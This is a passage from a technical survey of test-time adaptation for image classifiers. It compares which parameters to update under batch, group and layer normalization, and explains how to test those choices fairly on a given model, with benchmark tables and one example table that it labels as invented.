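| ZOTTA | How well features separate clean and shifted images | 64 clean and 64 shifted images | Higher accuracy |
| FORGE | Accuracy recovered by correcting that layer alone | Source data with synthetic corruptions | 19.6-point gain with 8 layers, 18.4 with all 21 |

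Lee and colleagues' rule, Auto-RGN, divides the length of each layer's gradient by the length of its parameter vector and gives layers with larger ratios a higher learning rate. Across the seven datasets above, it matched or beat tuning all the weights equally, but its average gain was well below the 2.8 points from choosing the best block with labels. A second rule, based on how consistent the gradients were across images, reached 17.3% when the classes were renumbered, compared with 85.9% for full tuning.

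Auto-RGN computed its gradients from labels, so a large gradient meant that changing the layer would reduce actual errors. A large entropy gradient means only that changing the layer would make predictions more confident. PALM, a 2024 method, also uses gradient size as its signal, but without labels. It takes the gradient of a measure of how far the predictions are from an even spread over the classes.

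*Hierarchical Adaptive networks with Task vectors for Test-Time Adaptation* (Ambekar, Hasny and colleagues, 2025) uses the entropy gradient in the opposite way. Its network has several classifier heads of different sizes, and for each batch the method selects the head with the smallest gradient, on the grounds that it needs the least adaptation. The method chooses between specially trained heads rather than layers in an ordinary network, but it shows that researchers don't agree on what a large gradient means when there are no labels.

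ZOTTA doesn't use gradients. At each layer, it sorts the features of clean and shifted images into two clusters without using their labels, then calculates purity, the share of images that belong to the majority type in their cluster. If one cluster has 50 clean and 14 shifted images and the other has the reverse, the purity is 100/128, or 0.78. A value near 0.5 means that the layer's features hardly distinguish the two types, so adaptation has little to correct there.

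Zhang and colleagues update layers with a purity of at least 0.6, though they may leave the shallowest ones frozen. In a vision transformer, they chose layers 3 to 5. In their plots, updating these layers worked better than updating all layers or those with the largest gradients. Updating layers 6 to 8, where purity was lower, reduced performance, as did updating the first layer.

ZOTTA estimates each gradient by making random changes to the parameters and comparing the resulting losses. These estimates get noisier as the number of parameters grows, so ZOTTA has an extra reason to update fewer of them. Selecting the same layers might help Tent less, because Tent calculates exact gradients by backpropagation and its loss doesn't pull the features' statistics toward those of clean images, as ZOTTA's does.

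FORGE, Rehan and colleagues' method for microcontrollers, measures each layer's importance directly. Before deployment, a developer corrects the channel statistics of one layer at a time on corrupted source images and records how much accuracy recovers. In a ResNet-20, the recovery ranged from 0.4 to 17 points depending on the layer. The three best layers gave 93% of the full benefit on corruptions not used in the ranking.

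The ranking was also fairly stable. When Rehan and colleagues ranked the layers on two separate sets of corruptions, five of the six most important layers were the same. But FORGE corrects means and spreads without learning from entropy, so its ranking indicates where the statistics need correcting, not necessarily where Tent should update scales and shifts.

A network with batch normalization already contains another possible signal. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery*, compare each channel's stored mean and standard deviation, μ_S and σ_S, with those of the test data, μ_T and σ_T. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions:

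D = [σ_T² + (μ_T − μ_S)²] / (2σ_S²) + ln(σ_S/σ_T) − 1/2.

D is 4.82 for the earlier channel whose mean rose from 2 to 5 in fog and whose standard deviation fell from 1 to 0.5. It would be zero if neither had changed. Jiang and colleagues combine the D values into a score for each layer and use it to decide which layers need separate statistics for different kinds of images in a batch. The score requires no labels or source images, so it would be easy to try using it to choose which scales and shifts to update.

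## How the choice depends on the type of network

Wang and colleagues developed Tent on networks with batch normalization, where recomputing the normalization statistics on test data corrects much of the distribution shift before any parameter changes. This correction isn't available in networks with group or layer normalization, so updating the scale and shift parameters has to correct more of the distribution shift.

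### What group and layer normalization leave uncorrected

Batch normalization standardizes each channel over the whole batch, while group normalization standardizes a group of channels within one image. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Its layer normalization standardizes the numbers within one token, which is a smaller set than the other two methods use.

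Group and layer normalization compute their statistics from the current input during both training and testing. They store no statistics from the source data for Tent to replace, so *tent.py* discards stored statistics only for batch normalization.

Suppose that a layer receives two tokens with four channels each, and that a corruption adds 4 to the first channel of both.

| Values | First token | Second token |
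|---|---|---|
| Clean | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Corrupted | 3, 1, −1, 1 | 5, −1, 1, −1 |
| Corrupted, after batch normalization | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Corrupted, after layer normalization | 1.41, 0, −1.41, 0 | 1.63, −0.82, 0, −0.82 |

Batch normalization recovers the clean values exactly, because the corruption raises the first channel's mean by 4 and the layer subtracts that mean. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of each token, which rises by only 1. The spread within each token changes too, so the corruption alters all four channels of the layer's output.

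A scale and shift for each channel could still restore these two tokens, but the first channel would need a scale of 9.1 and a shift of −13.9. If a third token has clean values of 1, 1, −1 and −1, no single scale and shift per channel can restore all three. Tent would also have to learn good values by minimizing the entropy of the predictions, whereas batch normalization computes its correction directly from the batch.

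Layer normalization handles other corruptions better. If a corruption adds 4 to all four channels, layer normalization removes the shift without any adaptation, while batch normalization with stored statistics does not. This may be one reason networks with group or layer normalization are often more accurate on corrupted images before adaptation.

### Batch and group normalization compared

Rusak and colleagues compared the small WideResNet described earlier, which has group normalization, with a version that has batch normalization. On CIFAR-10-C, the network with group normalization had the lower initial error, 18.6%, but entropy minimization reduced it by only 0.6 percentage points. With batch normalization, the error fell by 12.7 points, from 25.8% to 13.1%.

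Most of this difference probably comes from recomputing the statistics. In the earlier test of a larger WideResNet on CIFAR-10-C, that alone gave more than 90% of Tent's gain. If the proportion is similar here, the gradient steps added about one point with batch normalization, not much more than with group normalization.

Rusak and colleagues also tested BigTransfer, a ResNet-50 with group normalization, on ImageNet-C. Entropy minimization raised its mean corruption error (mCE) from 55.0 to 56.4, and robust pseudo-labeling lowered it only slightly, to 54.4. In an ordinary ResNet-50 with batch normalization, entropy minimization lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 51.6. No pretrained version of BigTransfer with batch normalization is available, so it is hard to separate the effect of the normalization layers from that of the training.

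*AcTTA* reports results for all three kinds of normalization at the highest severity of ImageNet-C. The table gives error rates.

| Network | Normalization | No adaptation | Recomputed statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Batch | 82.0% | 68.1% | 66.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Group | 69.5% | 69.5% | 69.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | Layer | 62.1% | 62.1% | 53.9% |

As expected, recomputing the statistics made no difference with group or layer normalization. The gradient steps didn't help the ResNet either, but they lowered the transformer's error by more than 8 points, so updating the scales and shifts can help even without batch statistics.

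Starting accuracy doesn't explain why Tent helps some networks and harms others. In the experiments by Jung and colleagues, a ResNet with group normalization and a vision transformer started out almost equally accurate, but Tent made the ResNet worse and the transformer much better. The two networks differ in much more than their normalization layers, and these experiments can't show which difference matters. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, Tent also reduced the error of networks built on self-attention, the main operation in a transformer, but it could recompute batch statistics in those networks.

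### Stability without batch statistics

*Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes batch normalization as a key obstacle to stable adaptation, because small, mixed or unbalanced batches give misleading statistics. Networks with group or layer normalization were more stable in the paper's experiments, but they still collapsed under entropy minimization, particularly when the shift was severe. During a collapse, the gradients first grew very large and then shrank rapidly. The features also became highly correlated, so different channels carried much of the same information.

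SAR² extends SAR with two penalties, one on correlated features and one on average features that are biased toward any class. In a continual test with an uneven order of classes, a ResNet-50 with group normalization was 21.9 points more accurate with SAR² than with SAR.

*The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods that update the network on one image at a time. The paper's own method, OriTTA, replaces entropy with a fixed target point in feature space for each class, chosen before adaptation using the frozen classifier head and one synthetic image per class. During adaptation, OriTTA moves a test image's features toward the target for the predicted class if they are already fairly close. It also resets the network if its predictions for a varied set of stored images concentrate on one class.

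The table gives accuracy at the highest severity of ImageNet-C, averaged over all 15 corruptions with the images shuffled. "Reset" means the network returned to its original state before each corruption. All methods update only scales and shifts.

| Method | ResNet-50 (group), reset | ResNet-50 (group), no reset | ViT-B/16 (layer), reset | ViT-B/16 (layer), no reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 24.1% | 1.3% | 51.0% | 47.9% |
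| EATA | 38.2% | 27.3% | 62.2% | 59.9% |
| SAR | 35.9% | 12.7% | 57.8% | 59.2% |
| DeYO | 42.9% | 12.5% | 62.9% | 60.7% |
| ReCAP | 46.9% | 13.9% | 65.0% | 61.4% |
| OriTTA | 49.6% | 40.8% | 65.6% | 62.9% |

Without resets, Tent lost nearly all its accuracy on the ResNet but only about three points on the transformer. Hwang and colleagues attribute the transformer's stability to layer normalization. That is plausible, but the transformer may also have been more stable because it trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of images, before its final training on ImageNet.

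The ResNet's failures were concentrated in a few corruptions. Even with resets, Tent reached 69.8% accuracy on brightness but only 1.5% on fog. Hwang and colleagues repeated the fog test with 100 random seeds, counting a run as a collapse if accuracy fell below 5%. Tent collapsed in every run, DeYO in 66% and ReCAP in 33%. EATA, SAR and OriTTA never collapsed. EATA and SAR also minimize entropy, so their additional safeguards presumably prevented collapse.

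Small batches can also hurt a transformer, even though layer normalization doesn't depend on batch size. In *AcTTA*'s experiments with batches of four, Tent raised the error of ViT-B/16 from 62.1% to 89.9%. Batches of four require 32 times as many updates as batches of 128 over the same images, and each gradient is noisier. Hwang and colleagues used settings meant for single images and got much better results with even smaller batches, so the learning rate is a likely cause.

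### All weights or only layer normalization

The best-known result in favor of updating a whole transformer comes from Rusak and colleagues. They adapted ViT-S/16, which is about the size of ResNet-50, to ImageNet-C. The model's mCE was 62.3 without adaptation. It fell to 51.8 when they updated the affine layers, 46.8 with bottleneck layers, 45.2 with the linear layers and 43.5 with all the weights. The affine update achieved a little over half of the full update's improvement.

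However, Rusak and colleagues ran this test with DINO, the self-supervised method that had originally trained the network, rather than with entropy minimization. DINO trains a student network to match a teacher network's soft labels, without human labels. The researchers kept this loss to see whether it would also work at test time. The experiment shows that a transformer can benefit from a full update, but not that a full update would be the better choice with entropy minimization alone.

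*Robustifying Vision Transformer without Retraining from Scratch by Test-Time Class-Conditional Feature Alignment* (Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa, 2022) compares updating four sets of parameters in ViT-B/16 with several losses. One set was the class token, a learned vector that the network processes along with the image's patches and uses to make its prediction. The table shows the error at the highest severity of ImageNet-C, where the unadapted network's error was 61.9%.

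| Parameters updated | Entropy (Tent) | Entropy plus diversity | CFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scales and shifts | 50.6% | 45.7% | 43.9% |
| Class token | 59.4% | 59.9% | 58.2% |
| Feature extractor | 56.2% | 43.9% | 41.8% |
| All weights | 59.1% | 44.0% | 41.8% |

Updating only the scales and shifts was clearly best under the entropy loss. The "entropy plus diversity" column uses the first two terms of SHOT's loss. Adding the diversity term lowered the full update's error by 15 points, making it slightly better than updating only the scales and shifts. Because the network, data and learning rate stayed the same, this is unusually direct evidence that the best parameters to update depend on the loss.

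CFA, which Kojima and colleagues propose, also worked better with larger updates. It matches the features' overall distribution and each class's average features to values stored from the source data. Those stored values tie the update to the original task, much as EATA's penalty does, but someone who has only the trained network can't compute them.

Entropy minimization on a larger transformer, ViT-L/16, gave the same ranking with smaller gaps. The error fell from 53.4% without adaptation to 42.3% when updating only the scales and shifts, 43.8% when updating the feature extractor, and 44.2% when updating all the weights. Updating all the weights instead of only the scales and shifts therefore does not necessarily increase the error more in a larger network.

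Kojima and colleagues used the same learning rate for every set of parameters, which could put the full update at a disadvantage. But they also clipped gradients to a total length of at most 1, so the full update couldn't take ever longer steps just because it had more parameters. Even Tent, which updates only the scales and shifts, failed badly on severe corruptions without clipping.

Entropy minimization can increase error even when it updates only the layer normalization parameters. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of ImageNet classes, Tent raised the error of ViT-B/16 from 64.1% to 68.3%, with large differences between runs. Adding the diversity term while updating the same parameters lowered the error to 56.1%.

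### Adapting the activation functions

*AcTTA* makes activation functions such as ReLU adjustable, replacing each function φ with

g(x) = φ(x − c) + [λ₋ + (λ₊ − λ₋) σ(b(x − c))] (x − c).

The center c moves the threshold, and λ₋ and λ₊ add slope on the negative and positive sides. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and b controls how sharply. The center and both slopes start at zero, so the network initially behaves as before.

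The table shows error rates under the entropy loss for a WideResNet-28 with batch normalization on CIFAR-10-C and a ViT-B/16 with layer normalization on ImageNet-C.

| Parameters updated | WideResNet-28 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 62.1% |
| Scales and shifts (Tent) | 18.5% | 53.9% |
| Scales, shifts and activations | 18.1% | 52.4% |
| Activations only | 17.0% | 55.3% |
| Centers only | 17.5% | 61.6% |

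The WideResNet did best with its scales and shifts frozen, while the transformer did best with everything in the table updated. *AcTTA* attributes the difference to their normalization layers. Batch statistics are noisy, and changing the scales and shifts may amplify that noise. Layer normalization treats each token separately, so its scales and shifts can complement the changes to the activations.

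However, the last two rows use a learning rate ten times as high as the others, so the improvement on the WideResNet may come from faster learning instead of the frozen parameters. The comparison still shows that the usual scales and shifts are not essential for good results on a network with batch normalization.

The centers-only result also gives some of the missing evidence on updating shifts without scales. In a WideResNet, a ReLU directly follows each batch-normalization layer, so raising the ReLU's center by c does the same thing as lowering the shift by c. Updating only the centers is therefore practically a shift-only update, and it had a lower error than Tent, though at the higher learning rate. In a vision transformer, the activation function follows a linear layer, so moving the activation's center is the same as changing that layer's bias. Updating only the centers there lowered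 the error by only half a point.

Changing the activations also helped where Tent had failed. On the ResNet-50 with group normalization, *AcTTA*'s version for convolutional networks lowered the error from Tent's 69.6% to 66.8%. Combined with ROID, a later method with a different loss, it lowered the error from 64.4% to 55.9%. A network with group normalization can evidently adapt, even if updating its scales and shifts with plain entropy minimization achieves little.

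### Low-rank updates in CLIP

*Uniformity First* (Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami, 2025) compared updating layer normalization to using low-rank adaptation (LoRA) in CLIP's image network. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the layer uses W + BA. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 4, it trains 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. Like the extra term in MixTTA, the added product can mix channels.

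UnInfo minimizes entropy and also encourages the features of different images to spread out evenly. It gives this second goal more weight when the predictions are unreliable. A slowly changing teacher network keeps the predictions from moving too quickly. The table gives average accuracy on ImageNet-C for a CLIP model with ViT-B/16.

| Method | Parameters updated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | None | 23.1% |
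| UnInfo | Layer normalization | 23.9% |
| UnInfo without the teacher | Layer normalization | 24.0% |
| UnInfo | LoRA | 27.1% |
| BATCLIP | LoRA | 2.2% |

LoRA worked best with UnInfo's loss but performed very badly in BATCLIP, a method that normally updates layer normalization. Adachi and colleagues conclude that LoRA's flexibility helps only when the loss keeps it stable. MixTTA similarly needed limits on its updates.

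Removing the teacher barely changed average accuracy for layer normalization, but the effect varied widely between corruptions. Accuracy fell from 29.2% to 20.7% on defocus blur, well below the unadapted model's 28.3%, and rose from 38.6% to 45.5% on pixelated images.

Entropy minimization by itself made the model collapse. Adachi and colleagues traced this to a bias that existed before adaptation. Under Gaussian noise, the unadapted model assigned 24% of the images to a single class, compared with 0.1% if the images were divided evenly among the 1,000 classes. Making such predictions more confident would mostly strengthen the bias. The LoRA result therefore doesn't show that updating LoRA parameters would work better than updating layer normalization when entropy minimization is used alone.

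Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, offer a reason why layer normalization alone can work well in CLIP. They divide an image's features into those that reflect its class, those irrelevant to the class, those that a corruption changes in the same way for every image, and random noise. Under their assumptions, the separation between the average features of two classes is

V = ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + d + s²‖δ‖² + s²n),

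where μ holds the class features, d is the number of irrelevant features, δ is the change common to all images, n is the number of noise features and s is the severity. If ‖μ‖², d, ‖δ‖² and n all equal 1, the separation is 0.5 for clean images, 0.25 at a severity of 1 and 0.1 at a severity of 2. On CIFAR-100-C, the measured separation had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy.

Mint updates layer normalization to increase this separation, using the model's own predictions as labels. Bao, Deng and He prove that one step lowers the scales of features that carry the common effect of the corruption. The step also raises the scales of class features if the predictions depend on them more than on irrelevant features or noise. The proof assumes that each feature carries only one kind of signal, which is the ideal case for scaling channels separately. If a corruption mixes signals within a channel,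 as in the earlier example of stripes and spots, scaling that channel cannot separate them.

With Mint's loss and a smaller CLIP model, updating all the layer-normalization parameters gave 71.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Updating the last transformer block gave 63.4%, and updating the layer that turns patches into tokens gave 63.6%. Small changes throughout the network were thus more useful than larger changes in one place, at least under this loss.

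### Which layers recent methods freeze

Many recent methods for transformers adopt Tent's choice without testing it. SAR, for example, bases its choice of frozen layers on earlier studies. *When Can Test-Time Adaptation Help Zero-Shot CT Vision-Language Models?* cites Tent for updating only scales and shifts, though it updates them only in selected blocks. Its method resets the model after every scan, so a poor choice of parameters is unlikely to cause lasting drift.

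OriTTA updates all the scales and shifts in ViT-B/16 except those of the final layer normalization. Hwang and colleagues list this setting without explaining it. One plausible reason is that this normalization acts directly on the features that OriTTA moves toward its fixed targets. Changing its shifts would move every image's features by the same amount, which could bring many of them closer to a target without making the classes easier to tell apart.

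OriTTA also varies the learning rate by type of normalization, using 0.00025 for layer normalization and one-eighth of that for batch and group normalization. Even if the rule for which parameters to update stays the same, the learning rate may therefore need to change with the type of network.

*AcTTA* tested how much of a network to adapt by making activation functions adjustable in a growing share of the layers. WideResNet-40 did best on CIFAR-100-C with about half of its activation functions adjustable, and ResNet-50 did best on ImageNet-C with about three-quarters. ViT-B/16, a transformer, did best with a quarter, at an error of 51.4%. Making all of its activation functions adjustable raised the error to 65.8%, worse than with no adaptation.

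## Testing the choice of parameters on a given model

The best parameters to update depend on the network, the loss, the learning rate and the length of the stream. Published results can narrow the options for a particular network, but they rarely identify the best one. A direct test requires the trained model, a way to produce shifted images and some labels for scoring the results. The test must be designed carefully, because a comparison that looks fair can easily favor one set of parameters.

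### Holding everything else constant

Two runs should differ only in which parameters the optimizer can change. They should use the same loss, images, image order, batch size and number of steps per batch, and compute the normalization statistics in the same way. Published studies often differ on these points. In *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note that earlier studies disagreed on whether a method could carry statistics over from one scan to the next, and that some set-ups risked leaking labels. They compared 20 methods under one protocol on the task of outlining organs and tumors in medical images, and found that no family of methods was best in every condition.

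Updating more weights takes more memory, which can limit the batch size. Boudiaf and colleagues found that methods that adapt a ResNet-50 did not fit on an 11 GB graphics card with batches above 128, and that a batch of 16 filled the memory with a ViT-B. If a full update fits only with smaller batches, the scale-and-shift run should use them too. Otherwise, the effect of noisier statistics from smaller batches could be mistaken for an effect of updating more weights.

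The comparison also needs the unadapted network as a baseline and, for batch normalization, a second baseline with recomputed statistics but no gradient steps. A useful check on the code is to set the learning rate to zero, which should make every parameter set give exactly the same predictions as the statistics-only baseline. If one doesn't, something else has changed, such as dropout being active. Two other useful checks are counting the parameters in the optimizer (53,120 for Tent on ResNet-50) and comparing the weights before and after one step.

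### A learning rate for each parameter set

Using the same settings throughout usually makes a comparison fairer. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) benchmarks ten methods and argues that inconsistent settings in earlier work make it hard to assess such methods thoroughly.

The learning rate is an exception, because the same rate has a much stronger effect on 25 million parameters than on 53 thousand. In the earlier tests of Tent and CoTTA, changing the shared rate reversed their ranking.

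A rough calculation can suggest where to start the search. By the earlier formula, the effect of a small step is proportional to the sum of the squared gradients. To give parameter set 2 the same initial effect as set 1, one can therefore use

η₂ = η₁ × (Σ₁ g²) / (Σ₂ g²),

where each sum covers the parameters in that set. In the earlier single-channel example, the sum was 0.146 for the scale and shift and 0.416 with three head weights added. A rate of 0.1 for the smaller set therefore corresponds to about 0.035 for the larger one. For Adam, the sums should use absolute values instead of squares.

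This matches only the first step, so a search is still needed, starting from the estimate. The search should include rates well above and below the estimate and give each parameter set the same number of trials. If the best rate is the highest or lowest one tried, the range needs to be wider. Changing the batch size also requires a new rate. When Rusak and colleagues used batches of 32 instead of 128 for a larger network, they reduced their learning rates in proportion.

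### An invented example

The table below uses invented figures to show how a shared learning rate can reverse a ranking. Suppose a ResNet-50 classifies 40.0% of a set of corrupted images correctly without adaptation and 50.0% with recomputed statistics. A developer tries five learning rates on a short stream and on one ten times as long.

| Learning rate | Scales and shifts, short | All weights, short | Scales and shifts, long | All weights, long |
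|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 50.0% | 52.1% | 50.3% | 54.6% |
| 0.00001 | 50.5% | 56.5% | 52.4% | 49.3% |
| 0.0001 | 53.0% | 51.2% | 55.0% | 14.0% |
| 0.001 | 55.4% | 9.0% | 47.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 38.0% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 0.1% |

If the developer tunes the learning rate for the scales and shifts on the short stream and reuses it for the full update, updating only the scales and shifts appears to be 46.4 points better. With a separate learning rate for each, the full update is 1.1 points better.

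Neither of those rates suits the long stream, where updating the scales and shifts gives 47.5% and updating all the weights gives 49.3%, both worse than making no gradient updates. After retuning, updating only the scales and shifts is better by 0.4 points. But updating all the weights worked best at the lowest rate in the table, so the developer would have to try even lower rates before drawing a conclusion.

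### How far to update, and in which directions

*A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (Wakayama, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why no single learning rate or number of steps suits every parameter set. It analyzes a model that updates some of its parameters on a few labeled examples and then answers a new query. The analysis treats the model's output as linear in the updated parameters, which is a reasonable approximation for a few small steps.

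Under this approximation, the update acts separately along several directions. Each direction has a strength λ, which measures how easily the chosen parameters can change the predictions along it. After T steps of size ρ, the update has corrected a share

1 − (1 − ρλ)^T

of the error in that direction. Correcting all of it would also fit the noise in the examples. In Wakayama's Gaussian model, the best share is

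λ / (λ + λ\*),

where λ\* is the ratio of the noise variance to the signal variance.

Suppose ρ is 0.1 and λ\* is 1. For a direction with a strength of 1, seven steps correct 52% of the error, close to the ideal 50%. For a direction with a strength of 4, seven steps correct 97%, well above the ideal 80%. Three steps correct 78%, which is much closer. In this model, unfreezing more parameters can raise the strengths but never lower them, so a larger set will often need fewer or smaller steps. Noisier examples also require fewer steps. If λ\* rises to 4, the ideal correction for the direction with a strength of 1 falls to 20%, which takes about two steps.

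The choice of parameters also determines the directions in which an update can change the model. A direction matters for a query only if it connects the query to the examples, so updating a larger set of parameters can fit the examples better without improving the answer to the query. Wakayama uses this to derive a score for choosing which transformer blocks and attention heads to update.

The theory assumes labeled examples and a squared-error loss. Tent has no labels, so it cannot measure the error that the formula corrects, and an entropy step can go in the wrong direction whatever its size. The result supports tuning each parameter set separately, but it doesn't provide a learning rate for entropy minimization.

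### Choosing the settings without test labels

Choosing the learning rate by its accuracy on the test images gives an optimistic estimate of performance, because a deployed system has no labels for the images it receives. Rusak and colleagues instead chose settings on four held-out corruption types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, changed color saturation and spatter) and kept those settings for the test corruptions and other datasets. Boudiaf and colleagues similarly used nine corruptions for validation and ten for testing.

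Settings chosen this way can work on quite different images. On ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions, entropy minimization with these settings lowered ResNet-50's error from 63.8% to 56.1%. But the settings failed on some of the six kinds of images in ImageNet-D, a dataset assembled by Rusak and colleagues. On infographics, adaptation raised the error of a large network, EfficientNet-L2, from 77.9% to 94.3%. Choosing the settings on the other kinds of images in ImageNet-D, instead of corruptions, gave worse results overall.

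*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) compared several rules for choosing settings. For Tent, it tried four learning rates, with and without momentum, and used batches of ten images. The table shows the accuracy of the settings each rule selected. The long streams repeat the test data ten times.

| Rule for choosing Tent's settings | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C, long | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-R, long |
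|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on source data | 59.9% | 60.4% | 37.4% | 37.9% |
| Best settings from ImageNet-C | 59.6% | 28.7% | 38.9% | 20.2% |
| Most consistent predictions on altered images | 59.6% | 36.1% | 38.3% | 37.8% |
| Lowest entropy | 5.3% | 1.9% | 11.0% | 1.8% |
| Highest accuracy on 100 labeled test images | 59.2% | – | 38.4% | – |
| Highest accuracy on all test labels | 60.2% | 60.4% | 38.9% | 38.9% |
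| No adaptation | 53.6% | 53.6% | 36.2% | 36.2% |

Choosing the settings with the lowest entropy was by far the worst rule, because a collapsed network has very low entropy. The rule did much better with batches of 128, probably because none of the settings made the network collapse. It gave 66.1% on CIFAR-100-C, against 67.6% for the best settings. Entropy may therefore help to choose among settings already known not to cause collapse, but it can't be used to find them.

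Settings from ImageNet-C worked well on streams of ordinary length but badly on long ones. Held-out streams should therefore contain different corruptions and be about as long as the real streams.

Choosing settings by their accuracy on source data reliably excluded those that had ruined the network, but it often led to overly cautious ones. On ImageNet-C, the settings chosen this way reached 28.0% accuracy, compared with 31.4% for the best available. This matters when comparing parameter sets, because a network that has hardly changed keeps its source accuracy. A sensible compromise is to discard any setting that loses too much source accuracy and choose among the rest using held-out corruptions.

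A few labels from the target data help considerably. With 100 labeled images, Cygert and colleagues usually came within one percentage point of the best settings. At 60% accuracy, an estimate from 100 images has a standard error of about five points, which is precise enough to detect a collapsed network but not to reliably distinguish two good ones. Those images should not count toward the final score.

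Cygert and colleagues point out that the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues used test labels to choose settings, which can overstate a method's performance in practice. The selection rule can also change which method looks better. When Cygert and colleagues chose settings with all the test labels, EATA ranked second of seven methods and Tent sixth. But Tent did better than EATA on average under four of the five rules that used no test labels. EATA has more settings to adjust, so it gains more when they are chosen with test labels.

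### Long streams and several orders

A single pass through a benchmark shows whether an update helps at first, so the test should also include a stream at least as long as the system will run between resets. Cygert and colleagues' results for AdaContrast, which updates all the weights, show how much the test conditions can matter. The table gives each method's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C with its best settings.

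| Test | Tent | AdaContrast |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 10 | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| Batches of 128 | 67.6% | 66.7% |
| Batches of 10, ten times as long | 60.4% | 49.5% |

AdaContrast led by about four points with small batches, but fell slightly behind with large ones and far behind on the longer stream. It uses a different loss from Tent, so the number of updated weights may not be the cause. Still, a test under only the first set of conditions would not have shown AdaContrast falling behind.

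A selection rule can also fail partway through a stream. In one of Cygert and colleagues' runs, the rule chose the best settings at the start, but accuracy then declined steadily. The rule did not switch to better settings until around the 1,100th batch.

The streams should also include the conditions that *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* identifies as common causes of failure: several shifts mixed together, small batches, and classes that arrive unevenly over time. If one of these conditions will never occur in deployment, a poor result under it need not determine which parameters to update.

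How many times a test needs repeating depends on the stream. When Rusak and colleagues adapted ResNet-50 to held-out corruptions with entropy minimization, the model's mCE had a standard deviation of only 0.04 between runs. But on the long CIFAR-100-C stream, results from the consistency rule for Tent had a standard deviation of 24 points across three runs, so some runs must have failed badly.

Each parameter set should be tested on the same orders, so that the results can be compared order by order. Suppose that the full update in the invented example leads by 1.9, −0.4, 2.2, 0.3 and 1.5 points in five different orders. The average lead is 1.1 points, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 2.5, so five orders would not be enough to tell which parameter set is better.

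### What to record

The test should record accuracy throughout the stream, because a good average can hide a decline near the end. The main warning sign is falling entropy with flat or falling accuracy.

| Pattern | Likely meaning | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy falls and accuracy rises above the statistics-only baseline | The gradient updates are helping | A longer stream |
| Entropy falls but accuracy stays flat or falls | Confidence is growing without better predictions | A lower rate or earlier resets |
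| Predictions concentrate on a few classes | Collapse may have begun | A reset, then a lower rate |
| Accuracy rises on target data but falls on source data | The network is losing what it learned in training | Restoring the original parameters when the shift ends |
| Neither entropy nor accuracy changes much | The update may be too weak to matter | A higher rate |

The last pattern is easy to mistake for stability.

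To measure how evenly predictions are spread over the classes, one can calculate the share of a few thousand images assigned to each class and take the entropy of those shares. The exponential of this entropy is an effective number of classes. It is 1,000 if a network predicts 1,000 classes equally often, and about 63 if half the images go to one class and the rest are spread evenly over the other 999. A single batch of 64 images is too small for this calculation.

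A low number doesn't always mean that adaptation has failed, since the stream may contain few classes or the network may have been biased from the start. Rusak and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 often labeled clip art as "comic book", infographics as "website" and sketches as "envelope". Running the frozen network on the same images shows how much of the imbalance existed before adaptation. This comparison needs no labels, so it can continue after deployment, when accuracy can no longer be measured.

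It also helps to measure calibration if the system acts on its confidence. In Rusak and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-C, adaptation raised the average calibration error from 2.3% to 10.6%, even though accuracy improved. (Their table gives identical figures for entropy minimization and robust pseudo-labeling, so one row may be a copying error.)

Memory and time should be measured on the actual device, at the batch size used in the accuracy tests, rather than estimated from the number of updated parameters. Cygert and colleagues found that Tent took 481 seconds to process CIFAR-100-C on an A100 graphics card, while AdaContrast took 1,233. They point out that a slower method would adapt to fewer images in a real stream, which an accuracy test without a time limit doesn't capture.

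### Judging a published comparison

The same checks apply to other people's results, starting with whether the researchers tuned the baseline as carefully as their own method. Tent's published mCE on ImageNet-C with ResNet-50 is 53.5. Rusak and colleagues reached 51.6 with the same loss and parameters by searching over learning rates and numbers of passes. EATA's published mCE is 51.2, so better tuning, possibly with extra passes through the data, accounts for most of its apparent advantage over Tent.

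A comparison of parameter sets is hard to interpret if it doesn't report the learning rate for each one. If all the sets shared a rate, a poor result from updating all the parameters shows only that this failed at that rate. If each set had its own rate, it also matters how the researchers chose it. Using test labels to choose the rates is less of a problem when every set gets the same number of trials, but the reported accuracy will still be higher than a user without labels should expect.
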